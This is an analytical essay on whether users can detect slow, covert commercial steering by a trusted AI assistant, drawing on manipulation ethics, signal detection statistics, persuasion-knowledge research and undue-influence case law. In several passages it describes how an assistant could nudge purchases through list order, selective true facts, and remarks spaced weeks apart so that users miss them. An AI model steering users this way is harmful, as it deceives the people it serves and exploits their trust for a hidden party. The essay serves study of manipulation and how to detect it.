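# Can people detect slow manipulation by an assistant they already trust?

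## What slow manipulation is and what counts as detecting it

Manipulation is a way of influencing people that differs from both reasoning with them and forcing them. Philosophers, lawyers and psychologists have mostly studied it between humans, in advertising, politics, medical consent and family life. More recently they have also studied manipulation by software, including AI assistants, which answer questions in ordinary language and which many people consult daily about what to buy, write or do. An assistant could serve someone other than its user, such as a company that pays for sales.

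Covert steering is influence on a person's choices towards an aim that the influencer hides from them. Slow manipulation is covert steering spread over many interactions, with each step small enough to pass as ordinary help. The influencer may be the firm that runs the assistant, but Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) explain in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that a system trained to maximise approval, clicks or viewing time can also pick up manipulative behaviour that its developers did not want. They note that a recommender system cannot addict anyone in a single step, but a capable one that optimises over many steps could shift a user gradually. They expect such long-run behaviour to be harder to detect and measure.

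### Manipulation and its neighbours

An assistant that recommends one running shoe over others is using rational persuasion if it reports that the shoe outlasted them in a wear test and the user can look up the test and decide. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) describe rational persuasion as an open appeal to a person's capacity for conscious choice, and they include honest incentives such as extra pay. Coercion instead removes every acceptable option but one. The victim understands what is happening and can explain afterwards why they gave in.

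Nudges are harder to classify. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term for any feature of how a choice is presented that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding options or much altering the economic incentives. Putting the shoe at the top of the list is a nudge. The ordering can be manipulative even though some shoe has to be at the top. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised in 2026) compares this to a crowded train, where passengers inevitably bump into each other but nobody is entitled to shove a rival out of the door. Susser and colleagues call a nudge manipulative when it is hidden and exploits a weakness in how people decide. A list that appears to be ranked by quality but is actually ranked by commission would qualify.

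Plain error differs from manipulation because it has no aim behind it. An assistant working from last year's prices may recommend the wrong shoe to everybody, every week, and cost them as much as a dishonest one would. This distinction is hard to draw for software. Carroll and colleagues suggest speaking of intent when a system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They mention one possible sign of intent, which is that the system adapts to keep or increase its influence. If the price list were corrected, a mistaken assistant should change its advice, while one that was steering users would probably find another argument for the same shoe.

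Manipulators often deceive people, but they can also manipulate with true statements. For example, someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane can list real recent crashes. An assistant can steer people in the same way by choosing which facts to mention, and a user who checks each fact will find nothing wrong.

### Must manipulation be covert?

Philosophers disagree about what all manipulation has in common. One view is that the manipulator bypasses the target's reason. On a strict reading, this covers subliminal advertising as people imagine it but hardly any everyday tactics. Counting every non-rational influence makes the view too broad, because it then includes graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview. Robert Noggle defended another view in 1996, that the manipulator induces a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, attention fixed on something irrelevant,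 or guilt out of proportion to the offence, as Iago does to Othello. This account fits nagging badly, because nagging wears people down without necessarily giving them a faulty belief or emotion. Researchers who test AI systems tend to borrow from both views. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) define manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason, and they cite Noggle's faulty mental state as its result.

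Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation is essentially hidden influence. They compare two groups of friends who influence someone who shouldn't drink. The first group openly tempts the person with fine martinis. The second, knowing that the person worries about their weight, quietly shares articles on the calories in alcohol where the person is bound to see them. On this account, only the second group manipulates, even though its influence does the person good. The person can recognize the temptation of the martinis and weigh it like any other consideration, but doesn't know that the articles were shared to influence them.

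Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, replies that plenty of manipulation happens in plain view. A father tells his adult daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, and she cancels the trip, although she may see exactly what he is doing. A marketing professional approaching thirty recognises that baby-product advertisements are targeting her, tries to ignore them, and still begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Susser and colleagues answer that either the target could not resist, which makes it coercion, or she could and did not, in which case bad reasons persuaded her. That seems a strained description of a guilt trip. Klenk also objects that if influence must stay hidden to count as manipulation, a salesman's flattery stops being manipulation when a car buyer sees through it, though the salesman has done exactly the same thing. Klenk proposes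 instead that manipulation is careless influence, in which the manipulator picks a method without caring whether it shows the target any reasons they may have.

Klenk is probably right that manipulation in general need not be covert. Slow manipulation is covert by definition, but his objection still matters for how one defines it. If an influence counted only while the target failed to notice it, then by definition nobody could ever detect it. So the definition of covert steering has to depend on what the influencer hides, whether or not the target finds out.

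People who are being manipulated don't know whose purpose the influence really serves. Someone who asks an assistant for advice knows that the answer will influence them, and the advice isn't manipulative merely because they don't understand how the software works. Susser and colleagues give the example of health warnings on cigarette packets. Few smokers know the psychology behind the warnings, but the warnings aren't manipulative, because people correctly assume that health officials want them to smoke less. If the alcohol industry turned out to have paid for the warnings to move people from smoking to drinking, the public would rightly feel manipulated. A user who takes a recommendation as advice chosen for their benefit is making the same kind of assumption about its purpose.

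### Noticing, identification and resistance

"Detecting" such steering can mean several things. Noticing means reporting, unprompted or when asked, that one is being steered. Identification means correctly saying what one was steered towards. Resistance means making the same choice one would have made without the steering. A person can do any one of these without the other two.

A person can notice manipulation, identify what it promotes, or resist it without doing the other two. Suppose three customers use an assistant that favours one brand of coffee. Ana notices the manipulation and tells a friend that the assistant is obviously selling her something, but she wrongly thinks it is pushing the cheapest brand, and she keeps buying the favoured one. Ben considers the advice even-handed and also buys the favoured brand, but he identifies it correctly when a researcher insists that he name the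 brand the assistant would favour if it favoured any. Carla suspects nothing and would guess the wrong brand, but she resists in the sense that the advice doesn't affect her choice, because she always buys what her sister drinks.

Ben's case has a close parallel in vision research, in experiments on people who miss a visible object because they are busy with another task. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, flashed an unexpected red line on a screen while people compared the arms of a cross. Of those who then denied having noticed anything unusual, 63.6% could still say which side the line had been on, where guessing would give 50%. The experiment doesn't show whether people have similar partial knowledge about advice, which they would receive over months of shopping rather than in a 200-millisecond flash. But studies of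 advice also need to compare users' answers with guessing. With five brands on offer, one in five users who pick at random will name the right one, so a study has to find a higher rate than that to show that users can identify the brand.

Ana's combination occurs with AI advisers. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave participants a neutral assistant, one with hidden aims, or one with hidden aims and a repertoire of psychological tactics. They collected participants' comments without asking about ulterior motives. In the financial scenarios, 13.2% of people whose assistant had only hidden aims and 28.9% of those whose assistant also had the tactics mentioned signs of such motives. Nobody with the neutral assistant did. But 86.8% and 78.9% of the two manipulated groups, respectively, called the assistant helpful.

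Counting only unprompted remarks of this kind probably misses some suspicions, since some people won't think to write theirs down. Asking "Did you notice any bias?" could bring out more of them, but users would then learn from the question that bias was possible and might search their memory for anything odd. Carroll and colleagues warn that merely asking people whether an AI system changed their behaviour can incline them to say yes, partly through acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a question suggests. People may also say no when they did notice something. Nartker and colleagues found their participants reluctant to report what they had seen, and suggest that people say no when they are unsure, or when a yes might show that they had neglected their task. A user who has followed an assistant's advice for months may have a similar reason to deny that anything was wrong with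 it. Asking also compromises later measurements, because someone who has heard the question will read the next recommendation differently.

### Hits, false alarms and d′

Researchers can handle much of this by putting the same question to people who used a neutral assistant. A yes from someone with a steering assistant counts as a hit, and a yes from someone with a neutral one counts as a false alarm. The statistics come from signal detection theory, which psychologists first developed to study how people detect faint sounds and lights, and now also apply to medical diagnosis, lie detection and jury verdicts.

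According to the theory, each user has some degree of suspicion, which varies from person to person and from day to day, and says yes when it passes a threshold. Steering, if it leaves any trace, raises suspicion on average. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average suspicion of steered and unsteered users, measured in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

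The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a hit rate of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 0.16 therefore give a d′ of 2. A d′ of 0 means people cannot tell the two situations apart.

Suppose 100 people use a steering assistant and 100 others use a neutral one. Sixty of the steered users say they noticed bias, and so do 30 of the unsteered users. Then d′ is 0.25 − (−0.52), or about 0.8, which indicates some sensitivity, but not much. Now suppose a second, warier set of users produces 90 hits and 75 false alarms. Their d′ is lower, at about 0.6, even though their hit rate is 90% rather than 60%. Reporting only the hits would hide this drop in sensitivity.

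A user who suspects everything never misses a case of steering, but their suspicion is uninformative because they would suspect an honest assistant too. Their hit rate and false-alarm rate are equal, so d′, the measure of sensitivity, is zero. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, call a general readiness to say yes or no "response bias", and regard separating it from sensitivity as the theory's main contribution to psychology. They cite jury research in which instructions about the meaning of reasonable doubt changed how willing jurors were to convict, but not how well they told the guilty from the innocent. Persuasion knowledge, meaning what a person believes about how, when and why others try to influence them, could change their threshold for suspicion, their sensitivity, or both.

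The measure is free of response bias only if suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups. Researchers cannot check this from yes-or-no answers; they need people to rate their suspicion on a scale. The measure also requires many answers, and a single user with a single assistant gives only one yes or no. A study like the one above therefore measures the sensitivity of a group and provides little information about any particular member.

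### One choice a week

In an invented example of gradual change, a user chooses one of five comparable products each week. One is made by a commercial partner of the firm that runs the assistant. Without steering, the user would pick that product 20% of the time, which is the baseline. The assistant raises this share by one percentage point a week for 40 weeks, to 60%. The steering effect is the difference between how often people choose an option with a steering assistant and with a neutral one. Here it grows from 1 percentage point in the first week to 40 in the last.

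| Week | Chance of choosing the partner's product | Steering effect | Partner purchases so far, unsteered (expected) | Extra purchases so far (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 1 point | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 30% | 10 points | 2 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 40% | 20 points | 4 | 2.1 |
| 30 | 50% | 30 points | 6 | 4.65 |
| 40 | 60% | 40 points | 8 | 8.2 |

By the end, the steering has roughly doubled the partner's sales to this user, but for a long time it is almost invisible. Ten weeks of steering add about half a purchase to an expected two. Chance alone produces larger swings, since nearly one in three unsteered users would pick the partner's product at least three times in ten weeks. Comparing one week with the next is hopeless because the underlying change is one percentage point and the user sees only what they bought.

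Suppose the user does look back in week 40 and sees that they now mostly buy a product they used to buy one week in five. This still does not show that anyone steered them. The product may have improved, its price may have dropped, or the user may have tried it and liked it. People change without manipulation, often for the better, so Carroll and colleagues reject a person's starting point as the standard of comparison. They prefer an estimate of how the person would have changed anyway, but admit that "anyway" is hard to define. For a recommender system it could mean random suggestions, a competitor's system or no system at all, and each would give a different baseline. A user who bought the product on slanted advice can also come to prefer it through use, and then has a good reason to keep buying it even though they were steered.

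To tell whether an assistant is manipulating a user, one would need to know what a neutral assistant would have advised the same user in the same week. An experimenter can give both assistants the same request and compare their answers. The user sees only one answer, and because the five products are comparable, that answer will nearly always be reasonable.

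## When buyers recognise a sales tactic

A user who cannot see what a neutral assistant would have advised has to rely on what they know about influence in general. Most people have learned a good deal about it from salespeople and advertisements, and consumer researchers have studied for three decades what buyers know and when they use it. Buyers often fail to use this knowledge, especially in situations that resemble an ordinary conversation with an assistant.

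### The persuasion knowledge model

Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, objected that theories of persuasion had ignored what ordinary people know about persuaders' goals and tactics. They described a sales pitch as an exchange between an agent, who wants to persuade, and a target, who wants to get what they need.

Suppose a man is trying on jackets in a shop. His topic knowledge is what he knows about jackets, such as what they cost and how long wool lasts. His agent knowledge is what he believes about the clerk, perhaps that clerks are pushy or that this one understands tailoring. His persuasion knowledge is what he believes about sales tactics, including which ones clerks use and why, whether they work, whether they are fair, and what a customer can do about them.

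A clerk tells a shopper that a jacket suits him. At first he takes the remark as an opinion about the jacket, and so as a small reason to buy it. Then he remembers that clerks in other shops praised everything he tried on, and he takes it as a sales tactic instead. Friestad and Wright call this switch a change of meaning. The remark is now mainly evidence about the clerk, who seems less sincere.

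Kirmani and Campbell explain in *Taking the Target's Perspective* that to recognise the tactic, the customer must notice the remark, compare it with what he remembers and infer a motive behind it. He decides how to respond only after that, and he may still buy the jacket. Kirmani and Campbell identified 15 ways consumers respond to persuasion. Some are defensive, such as confronting the salesperson or walking away, but consumers also use salespeople to get what they want, for instance by having them search the stock.

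Children tend to take what people do at face value until about the age of 11, and people keep learning to recognise tactics as adults. A customer who meets several salespeople who all claim to share his hobbies may conclude that claiming to have things in common is a sales tactic. He can also learn this from an article. Kirmani and Campbell leave open whether someone who has learned to recognise this tactic in a shop would also recognise it in an advertisement or outside commerce.

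In Friestad and Wright's model, a shopper who mistakes an honest compliment for a pitch is using persuasion knowledge just as much as one who catches a real pitch. Studies built on the model can therefore show what makes people suspicious without showing how well they tell tactics from honest remarks, which is what sensitivity (d′) measures. Kirmani and Campbell also had 36 business students keep a six-week online diary of attempts to persuade them, noting when they had realised what was going on. Such a diary is good evidence about how people respond to the attempts they notice, but it cannot include the ones they missed.

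### Why an onlooker is more suspicious than the customer

Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, investigated when people infer a motive behind a salesperson's behaviour. In their experiments, a salesperson flattered a customer either before or after the customer bought something. A motive for the flattery is easier to think of before the sale, because afterwards the salesperson seems to have little left to gain. Some participants judged the salesperson from the customer's position and others from an onlooker's. The researchers reasoned that a customer has less attention to spare than an onlooker, because the customer has to keep up the conversation while deciding what to buy.

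Customers and onlookers both suspected a motive when the flattery came before the sale, and both thought the salesperson less sincere for it. When it came afterwards, onlookers were still sceptical but customers were more trusting. This is a little surprising, since we might expect customers, whose own money is at stake, to be more alert than onlookers.

Chen Xing's *Notes on Campbell & Kirmani (2000)* bases the explanation on two stages of judgement. People first form a quick impression from behaviour, such as "she seems nice". They then correct it for any motive the other person might have, which takes effort. A busy customer tends to stop after the first stage unless the motive is obvious.

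The customers did know that salespeople flatter in order to sell. Busy customers became more suspicious when the researchers first brought persuasion motives to mind in a way unrelated to the sale. Reminding them of persuasion tactics in general did not have this effect. When the researchers instead put unrelated ideas into onlookers' minds, even the onlookers stopped looking for a motive.

Customers are busier than onlookers, but they also received the compliment and may simply enjoy believing it. The reminders suggest that this isn't the whole explanation, since a reminder makes a motive easier to think of without making the compliment less pleasant. A more serious limitation is that the onlookers were not necessarily more accurate, because a salesperson who praises a jacket after the customer has paid may well mean it.

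Darren Dahl of the University of British Columbia and his colleagues had 102 students buy sunglasses from clerks who complimented them before the purchase, after it or not at all. Students distrusted the flattering clerks even when the compliment came after they had paid. Dahl's co-author Darke told Florida State University (2007) that it has become "the consumer's default position to react negatively" to apparent manipulation. This result and Campbell and Kirmani's can both be true because the two teams made different comparisons. Campbell and Kirmani compared customers with onlookers, while Dahl's team compared flattered customers with customers who heard no flattery. A customer can trust a flattering clerk less than a clerk who just chats, and still trust the flatterer more than a bystander would.

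In both sets of experiments, the person paying the compliment was recognisably there to sell. Kirmani and Campbell note that many shoppers hear even "May I help you?" as the start of a pitch. The same words from an assistant are more likely to sound like an ordinary offer of help. Like a customer, the assistant's user is also busy with a task, such as writing a letter or booking a hotel, and usually has nobody looking on. Kirmani and Campbell found that shoppers sometimes bring a companion as a strategy, and one advantage is that the companion has attention free to spot unwanted persuasion.

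### Advertisements that look like news

Suspicion of salespeople is less helpful when buyers can't see the seller. Native advertising, for example, is paid content designed to look like the articles around it, and a label such as "sponsored" may be the only clear sign that somebody paid for it. Like people using an assistant, its readers come for information and get some.

The University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize* describes two experiments by Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans. In the first, people read two online stories, one of which was a native advertisement quoting an executive of a fictitious company. The researchers tested twelve versions of the advertisement, varying the label's wording and whether it appeared at the top, middle or bottom of the page. Only 17 of 242 readers, or 7%, identified it as advertising.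 Readers were seven times more likely to recognise it when the label said "advertising" or "sponsored content" than when it used phrases like "brand voice" or "presented by".

In the second experiment, Wojdynski and Evans tracked readers' eyes. When the label was at the top of the page, 40% of readers looked at it, compared with 60% when it was at the bottom and 90% when it was in the middle. Yet only 17% of readers identified the article as advertising. Many people must have looked at the label without concluding that they were reading an advertisement, so the article's meaning did not change for them in the way Friestad and Wright describe.

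Later studies found much the same. Michelle Amazeen reports in Boston University's *Content Confusion in an Era of Fake News* that when she and Wojdynski showed a labelled native advertisement to a representative sample of 800 US residents, fewer than 10% recognised it as commercial. She adds that in studies of digital news, typically fewer than one person in four can identify one.

In *Going Native*, Hyman and Franklyn found a higher recognition rate with a wider range of material. They tested whether people could tell which items were paid, using 16 native advertisements, 5 ordinary ones and 8 pieces of news or editorial content. Overall, 37% of respondents thought the native advertisements were paid content, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones. The task may explain part of the difference from the other studies, because people who are sorting paid from unpaid content are already looking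 for advertising. Modest changes to the labels raised recognition noticeably.

A figure like 37% is also hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate. If 10% of people mistook genuine articles for paid content, d′ would be about 0.95, which is fair sensitivity. If 30% did, d′ would be about 0.2, which is little better than guessing.

Covert steering would probably be harder to recognise than these advertisements because it has no label. But the experiments tested readers on a single article or a handful of examples. Someone who talks to the same assistant for months has many more chances to become suspicious, though each chance may be slight.

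### When suspicion does not protect the buyer

Recognising a tactic usually makes people harder to persuade. In their meta-analysis *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), Eisend and Tarrahi statistically pooled the results of many studies. They report that in most studies persuasion knowledge leads people to do more to cope with the persuasion attempt and to think less of what the marketer did. But the findings vary considerably.

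The best-understood trigger of persuasion knowledge is an open statement that somebody paid for the content. Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues pooled 57 data sets from 61 papers on such disclosures. Disclosure increased recognition, persuasion knowledge and resistance, and lowered people's opinion of the brand and the source.

Researchers have focused less on how the seller's own behaviour arouses suspicion. Eisend and Tarrahi (2022), in *How Marketer Actions Influence Persuasion Knowledge*, found that the relationship between the two is nonlinear. Kirmani and Campbell describe one such pattern in how buyers react to a seller's effort. Up to a point, buyers take expensive advertising or a generous guarantee as a sign of a good product, but beyond that point they begin to wonder what is wrong with a product that needs so much promotion. An assistant that mentions a partner's running shoe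 once, in the third line of a useful answer, would stay well below the level of promotion that arouses suspicion.

Several studies found that people can recognise a tactic and still be affected by it. The American Marketing Association's *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals* describes research by Chan and Sengupta on flattery with an obvious ulterior motive. People discounted the compliments when they thought about them, but their initial favourable reaction persisted alongside the more sceptical judgement.

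Recognising a tactic can even help the persuader. In *Beyond Skepticism*, Isaac and Grayson report four studies in which drawing on their knowledge of persuasion tactics could lead people to find a source more credible. Kirmani and Campbell describe an experiment by Ahluwalia and Burnkrant with rhetorical questions. When the questions stood out, people who knew a lot about persuasion tactics asked themselves why the persuader was using them. They then became easier to persuade if they already liked the persuader, and harder if they didn't. After a year of good advice from an assistant, a user who notices it praising a product warmly could easily decide that the product must be excellent.

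*Sales and Sincerity* (2008) reports experiments on how people respond to someone a company pays to recommend its product. Disclosing the payment improved listeners' opinion of the recommender, but only if they could give the conversation their full attention. Depending on which kind of relationship the researchers had brought to mind, people could find the recommender less sincere yet be more willing to accept the offer. A survey that measured only users' trust in an assistant could therefore misjudge how much the assistant was influencing them.

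### The belief that tactics work only on others

People who know about a tactic may still assume that it works on everyone but themselves. Kirmani and Campbell discuss experiments by Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues (2002) on this "illusion of invulnerability". The team taught participants to distinguish advertisements that cite a genuine expert from those that present someone without relevant expertise as an authority. Afterwards, participants found the misleading advertisements less persuasive and the honest ones more persuasive. This is better than general suspicion, which would have made both less persuasive.

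The lesson worked best when the researchers also showed participants that they had just fallen for a misleading advertisement. Telling them they were vulnerable helped much less. Kirmani and Campbell conclude that people who learn that a tactic works on others don't necessarily think it works on them, and that this confidence makes them easier to persuade.

The same confidence makes persuasion knowledge harder to measure. Researchers often use a six-item scale on which people rate statements such as "I can see through sales gimmicks used to get consumers to buy". High scorers do behave differently from low scorers, as they did with the rhetorical questions, but someone who wrongly believes that they see through everything would also score high. For the same reason, a user's assurance that they would notice their assistant selling them something is weak evidence that they would.

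Sagarin's correction required the researchers to know which advertisement was misleading and to point to it straight away. When a user's purchases drift towards one brand over 40 weeks, there is no single moment to point to, and nobody can show the user which purchases the assistant caused.

### Would an assistant arouse the same suspicion?

The experiments suggest that people become suspicious when they can see a motive, know the tactic, have attention to spare or find the timing odd. Some of these conditions would be more common than others in daily use of an assistant.

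Shoppers know that a clerk wants to make a sale. One told Kirmani and Campbell of a saleswoman that "her goal clearly is to get me to make a purchase", and thought her helpfulness a natural way of pursuing it. Consumers generally see marketing agents as persuaders first and helpers second. They probably see an assistant as a helper first, because most of what it does for them has nothing to do with buying. They may also not know which companies, if any, pay the firm behind it. A "sponsored" label could reveal the motive, and so could a general warning. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) found that telling people beforehand that language models can have motives beyond accuracy roughly halved the effect of political persuasion. Without a label or warning, users would usually see no sign of a sales motive. That is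 probably the most important cue, since reminders of motives were what made Campbell and Kirmani's busy customers suspicious.

Kirmani and Campbell list sales techniques that lead people to infer an ulterior motive, including flattery, attacks on a competitor, expensive options set as the default, and price comparisons that cover only some brands. If an assistant used these, users would have a fair chance of recognising them. That fits the financial scenarios of Sabour and colleagues, in which psychological tactics made remarks about ulterior motives more common. But an assistant can also steer people through the order of a list or the choice of facts, which few users would recognise as sales techniques. Even among the listed techniques, users can spot an incomplete comparison only if they know what is missing.

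Someone writing to an assistant has more time than a customer facing a clerk. They can stop, reread the answer or show it to a friend, which should make a sales tactic easier to detect. However, Kirmani and Campbell stress that people need motivation as well as ability to infer a motive, and many people consult an assistant in order to think less about a task. Motivation also depends on what is at stake. Kirmani and Zhu found in *Regulatory Focus and the Use of Persuasion Knowledge* that people concerned with avoiding mistakes are more likely to suspect manipulation. A user would probably examine advice about a mortgage more closely than advice about coffee, and so be least likely to notice manipulation in small, repeated purchases.

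A compliment just before a sale is suspicious because the two are so close together. An assistant that talks to the same person every day can space them out. It could remark in March that heavy shoes tire the legs and recommend its partner's light shoe in May, when the user has probably forgotten the remark or come to regard it as their own opinion. In a long relationship, everything said after one purchase is also said before the next, so users can't rely on the distinction between the two, as Campbell and Kirmani's customers did. Dahl's sunglasses buyers were suspicious whatever the timing, but they were dealing with a salesperson, and users probably wouldn't be as suspicious by default of an assistant they consult about everything.

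### Learning a new medium's tactics

All of this describes people who have not yet learned how an assistant might sell to them, and they may learn. Friestad and Wright expected persuasion knowledge to keep developing through adulthood as marketers introduce new tactics. Chen Xing's *Notes on Friestad & Wright (1994)* concludes that some findings about persuasion therefore hold only for their time. A tactic can become less effective once enough people recognise it, so an experiment run before then would underestimate how well later buyers resist it. Wojdynski likewise thought that recognition of native advertising might change as the novelty wore off.

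Studies of native advertising give only modest support to this hope. Amazeen and Wojdynski's later experiment still found recognition below 10%, although it used a different advertisement and sample, so the figures don't measure a trend. Teaching people about the tactic has shown more promise than waiting for recognition to improve. Amazeen and Muddiman's *Saving Media or Trading on Trust?* again found that readers had trouble recognising labelled native advertisements, but an "inoculation" message, which prepares people for a tactic before they meet it, made recognition more likely.

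Being deceived can also make people more distrustful in general. Darke and Ritchie found that deceptive advertisements made consumers more negative about later ones, including those from other companies. If a scandal about one assistant had this effect, users would catch more cases of steering but also accuse more honest assistants.

Buyers learn to recognise a tactic from experience most easily when it recurs in a recognisable form and its purpose eventually becomes clear. The customer in Kirmani and Campbell's example grew suspicious of salespeople who claimed to share his hobbies, because several had done so and then tried to sell him something. Users could probably learn the same way to recognise an assistant that flatters them before recommending a purchase. They would find it harder to learn that an assistant leaves out one brand's faults, because they would need to know about those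 faults from another source. Someone who uses only one assistant also has nothing to compare it with, and would probably learn more from other people's complaints about it than from their own experience with it.

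## Undue influence: court cases where trust was abused

Undue influence is a legal ground for undoing a gift, contract or will obtained by abusing a person's trust or dependence. For more than two centuries, English judges have dealt with cases of people who trusted the wrong person and saw nothing wrong at the time. In the leading cases, the influence came from parents, husbands, bank managers and the head of a religious order, so the victims had less reason to be suspicious than a shopper dealing with a clerk. A court can find abuse of trust even if the victim never noticed it.

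### How a court infers influence

The House of Lords in *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001) restated the law while deciding eight appeals, each about a wife who had put up her home as security for her husband's business debts. Lord Nicholls, who gave the leading opinion, described two kinds of unacceptable conduct. One is overt pressure, such as an unlawful threat. The other is taking unfair advantage of influence that grew out of a relationship, which may involve no specific act of persuasion. A person who leaves their affairs to someone they trust tends to agree to whatever that person proposes.

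Lawyers call undue influence "actual" when the claimant proves improper pressure directly, and "presumed" when the court infers the abuse from the circumstances. In the High Court of Justice case *Thompson v Foy* (2009), Mr Justice Lewison explained that these are only different ways of proving the same thing.

To raise a presumption of undue influence, a claimant has to prove that they placed trust and confidence in the other person, or that the other person had gained ascendancy over them. They must also show that the transaction "calls for explanation", meaning that ordinary motives do not readily explain it. The burden of producing evidence then shifts to the trusted person, who loses without a satisfactory explanation. In *Bainbrigge v Browne* (1881), an impoverished father persuaded his inexperienced children to pledge their future inheritance for his mortgage debts. The father did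 not appear in court to explain himself, and the children won without direct evidence of pressure. English courts do not extend this presumption to wills, where the challenger has to prove coercion.

In some relationships, including parent and child, solicitor and client, and doctor and patient, courts assume that one party has influence over the other, so the claimant need not prove trust. The transaction must still call for explanation before courts presume undue influence. Lord Nicholls thought it would be absurd to presume it whenever a child gives a parent a Christmas present or a client agrees to pay a solicitor's reasonable fees. The greater the disadvantage to the vulnerable person, the more convincing the explanation has to be.

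The trusted person usually defends the transaction by showing that the claimant had independent advice. An outsider with no stake in the transaction should have explained it and its consequences, but need not have approved of it. Such advice is evidence but does not settle the case because, as Lord Nicholls observed, someone may fully understand a large gift and still be making it under another person's influence.

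### Who recognised the influence, and when

In *Tate v Williamson* (1866), an Oxford undergraduate sold his estate to his financial adviser for half its value. He never complained, and he drank himself to death at 24. His executors challenged the sale, and Lord Chelmsford set it aside without needing to know what the young man had thought of his adviser. The court held that an adviser could not keep an advantage gained at the expense of someone who confided in him, even if the same sale between strangers would have been valid.

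In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), Miss Allcard came to see her gifts differently only after she had left the people who received them. She joined an Anglican sisterhood in 1871 and took vows of poverty and obedience. Three days after becoming a member, she made a will leaving everything to its superior, Miss Skinner, and she later gave her railway stock too. The order's rules forbade sisters to seek outside advice without the superior's permission. When a lower court heard the case, The Spectator reported evidence that Miss Allcard was unusually intelligent and had taken good advice, though not from a lawyer.

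She left in 1879. Her first Catholic director then talked her out of reclaiming the money, and she did not sue until about six years after leaving. The Court of Appeal found undue influence but held that she had waited too long. It measured the delay from the end of the influence, since a person cannot be expected to challenge a superior they still obey. Even if she had sued promptly, she would have recovered only the money that the order had not already spent in line with her wishes.

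Influence can also pass from one adviser to the next. *Lloyds Bank Ltd v Bundy* (1974), decided by the England and Wales Court of Appeal, concerns Herbert Bundy, an elderly farmer who had banked for many years at the same Salisbury branch as his only son. In May 1969 an assistant manager asked Bundy to guarantee more of the debts of his son's company and left the papers with him overnight. Bundy's solicitor told him that £5,000 was the most he could afford to put into his son's affairs, and Bundy signed a guarantee for that sum.

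That December a new assistant manager, Mr Head, arrived with forms already filled in. They raised the bank's claim on the farmhouse to £11,000, though the house was worth about £10,000 and was all Bundy owned. Bundy had never met Head, but he signed at once. "I simply sat back and did what they said," he testified. Sir Eric Sachs, one of the appeal judges, described Head as the last in a chain of bank officials who had earned or inherited the family's trust.

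Bundy's solicitor was the first to raise the alarm, going to the bank five months later, when the company had collapsed. Bundy himself still thought Head had been genuine, and by the trial he remembered too little to be a useful witness. The case was decided instead on Head's admission that Bundy had "relied on me implicitly to advise him about the transaction". The trial judge had found for the bank because he thought undue influence meant making someone a "mere puppet". The appeal judges corrected him and cancelled the guarantee.

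The judges accepted that Head meant no harm and had not noticed any conflict of interest, but the bank still lost. The bank also argued that Bundy was so determined to help his son that he would have signed anyway. Sachs replied that good advice might well have changed his mind, and that once a bank has failed in this duty there is normally "no room for debate" about what would otherwise have happened. Sachs thus declined to compare what Bundy did with what he would have done if the bank had met its duty, but measuring a steering effect requires that kind of comparison.

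The wives in *Etridge* mostly raised undue influence when a bank tried to take possession of their homes. The House of Lords allowed the appeals of four wives and dismissed those of three, including Mrs Etridge. It also said that, before a wife signs, a solicitor should see her without her husband, explain in plain language that she could lose her home, and make clear that the decision is hers.

The solicitor does not have to establish that the wife is free of undue influence. Lord Nicholls thought solicitors were badly placed to find this out, and expected that most wives would be outraged by the questions they would have to ask. The solicitor's role is therefore to reduce the risk of abuse, and even a trained professional who sees the client alone and looks at the disputed document cannot be relied on to detect it.

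### Claims that failed

*National Westminster Bank v Morgan* (1985) superficially resembles Bundy's case. Mrs Morgan and her husband were about to lose their house to another lender, and the bank refinanced the loan. A manager visited the house to get her signature and assured her, wrongly but in good faith, that the mortgage would not cover her husband's business debts. When the bank later sought possession, she alleged undue influence, but the House of Lords rejected her claim. The manager had not become her trusted adviser, and the loan had rescued her home on ordinary terms, so undue influence was not needed to explain why she agreed to it.

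The judges in *Morgan* called the missing element "manifest disadvantage". The label later caused trouble in cases where a wife guaranteed her husband's overdraft, because she got nothing in return but the family might live off the business. Lord Nicholls dropped the label in *Etridge* and went back to asking whether ordinary motives could account for the transaction. He thought they usually could when a wife supported her husband's business.

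*Thompson v Foy* is a harder case because the claimant lost her house. Marion Thompson, a widow in her seventies, first planned to sell it to her daughter Julie Foy, who had built an extension there, and receive about £200,000. The mortgage company would not lend enough on a sale below market value, so Mrs Thompson gave Mrs Foy the house on the understanding that she would mortgage it and pay her mother the £200,000. When her sister questioned the plan, Mrs Foy asked, "Do you think I'd rip off my own mother?" She mortgaged the house but refused to pay.

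Mrs Thompson's other daughter warned her repeatedly that she could end up with nothing. Her solicitor, Mark Bilton, questioned her about the plan and sent more than five pages of written advice, but she resented his questions, did not want to see him alone and eventually ended his instructions. Estates Gazette's *Thompson v Foy; The Mortgage Business v Foy and another* records that the court dismissed her claim. Lewison accepted that grief had left her vulnerable, but he did not think the daughter she was suing dominated her, and noted that Mrs Thompson had refused to move to Spain with the family. He added that if someone enters a transaction freely, the other side's later breach of a promise does not taint it.

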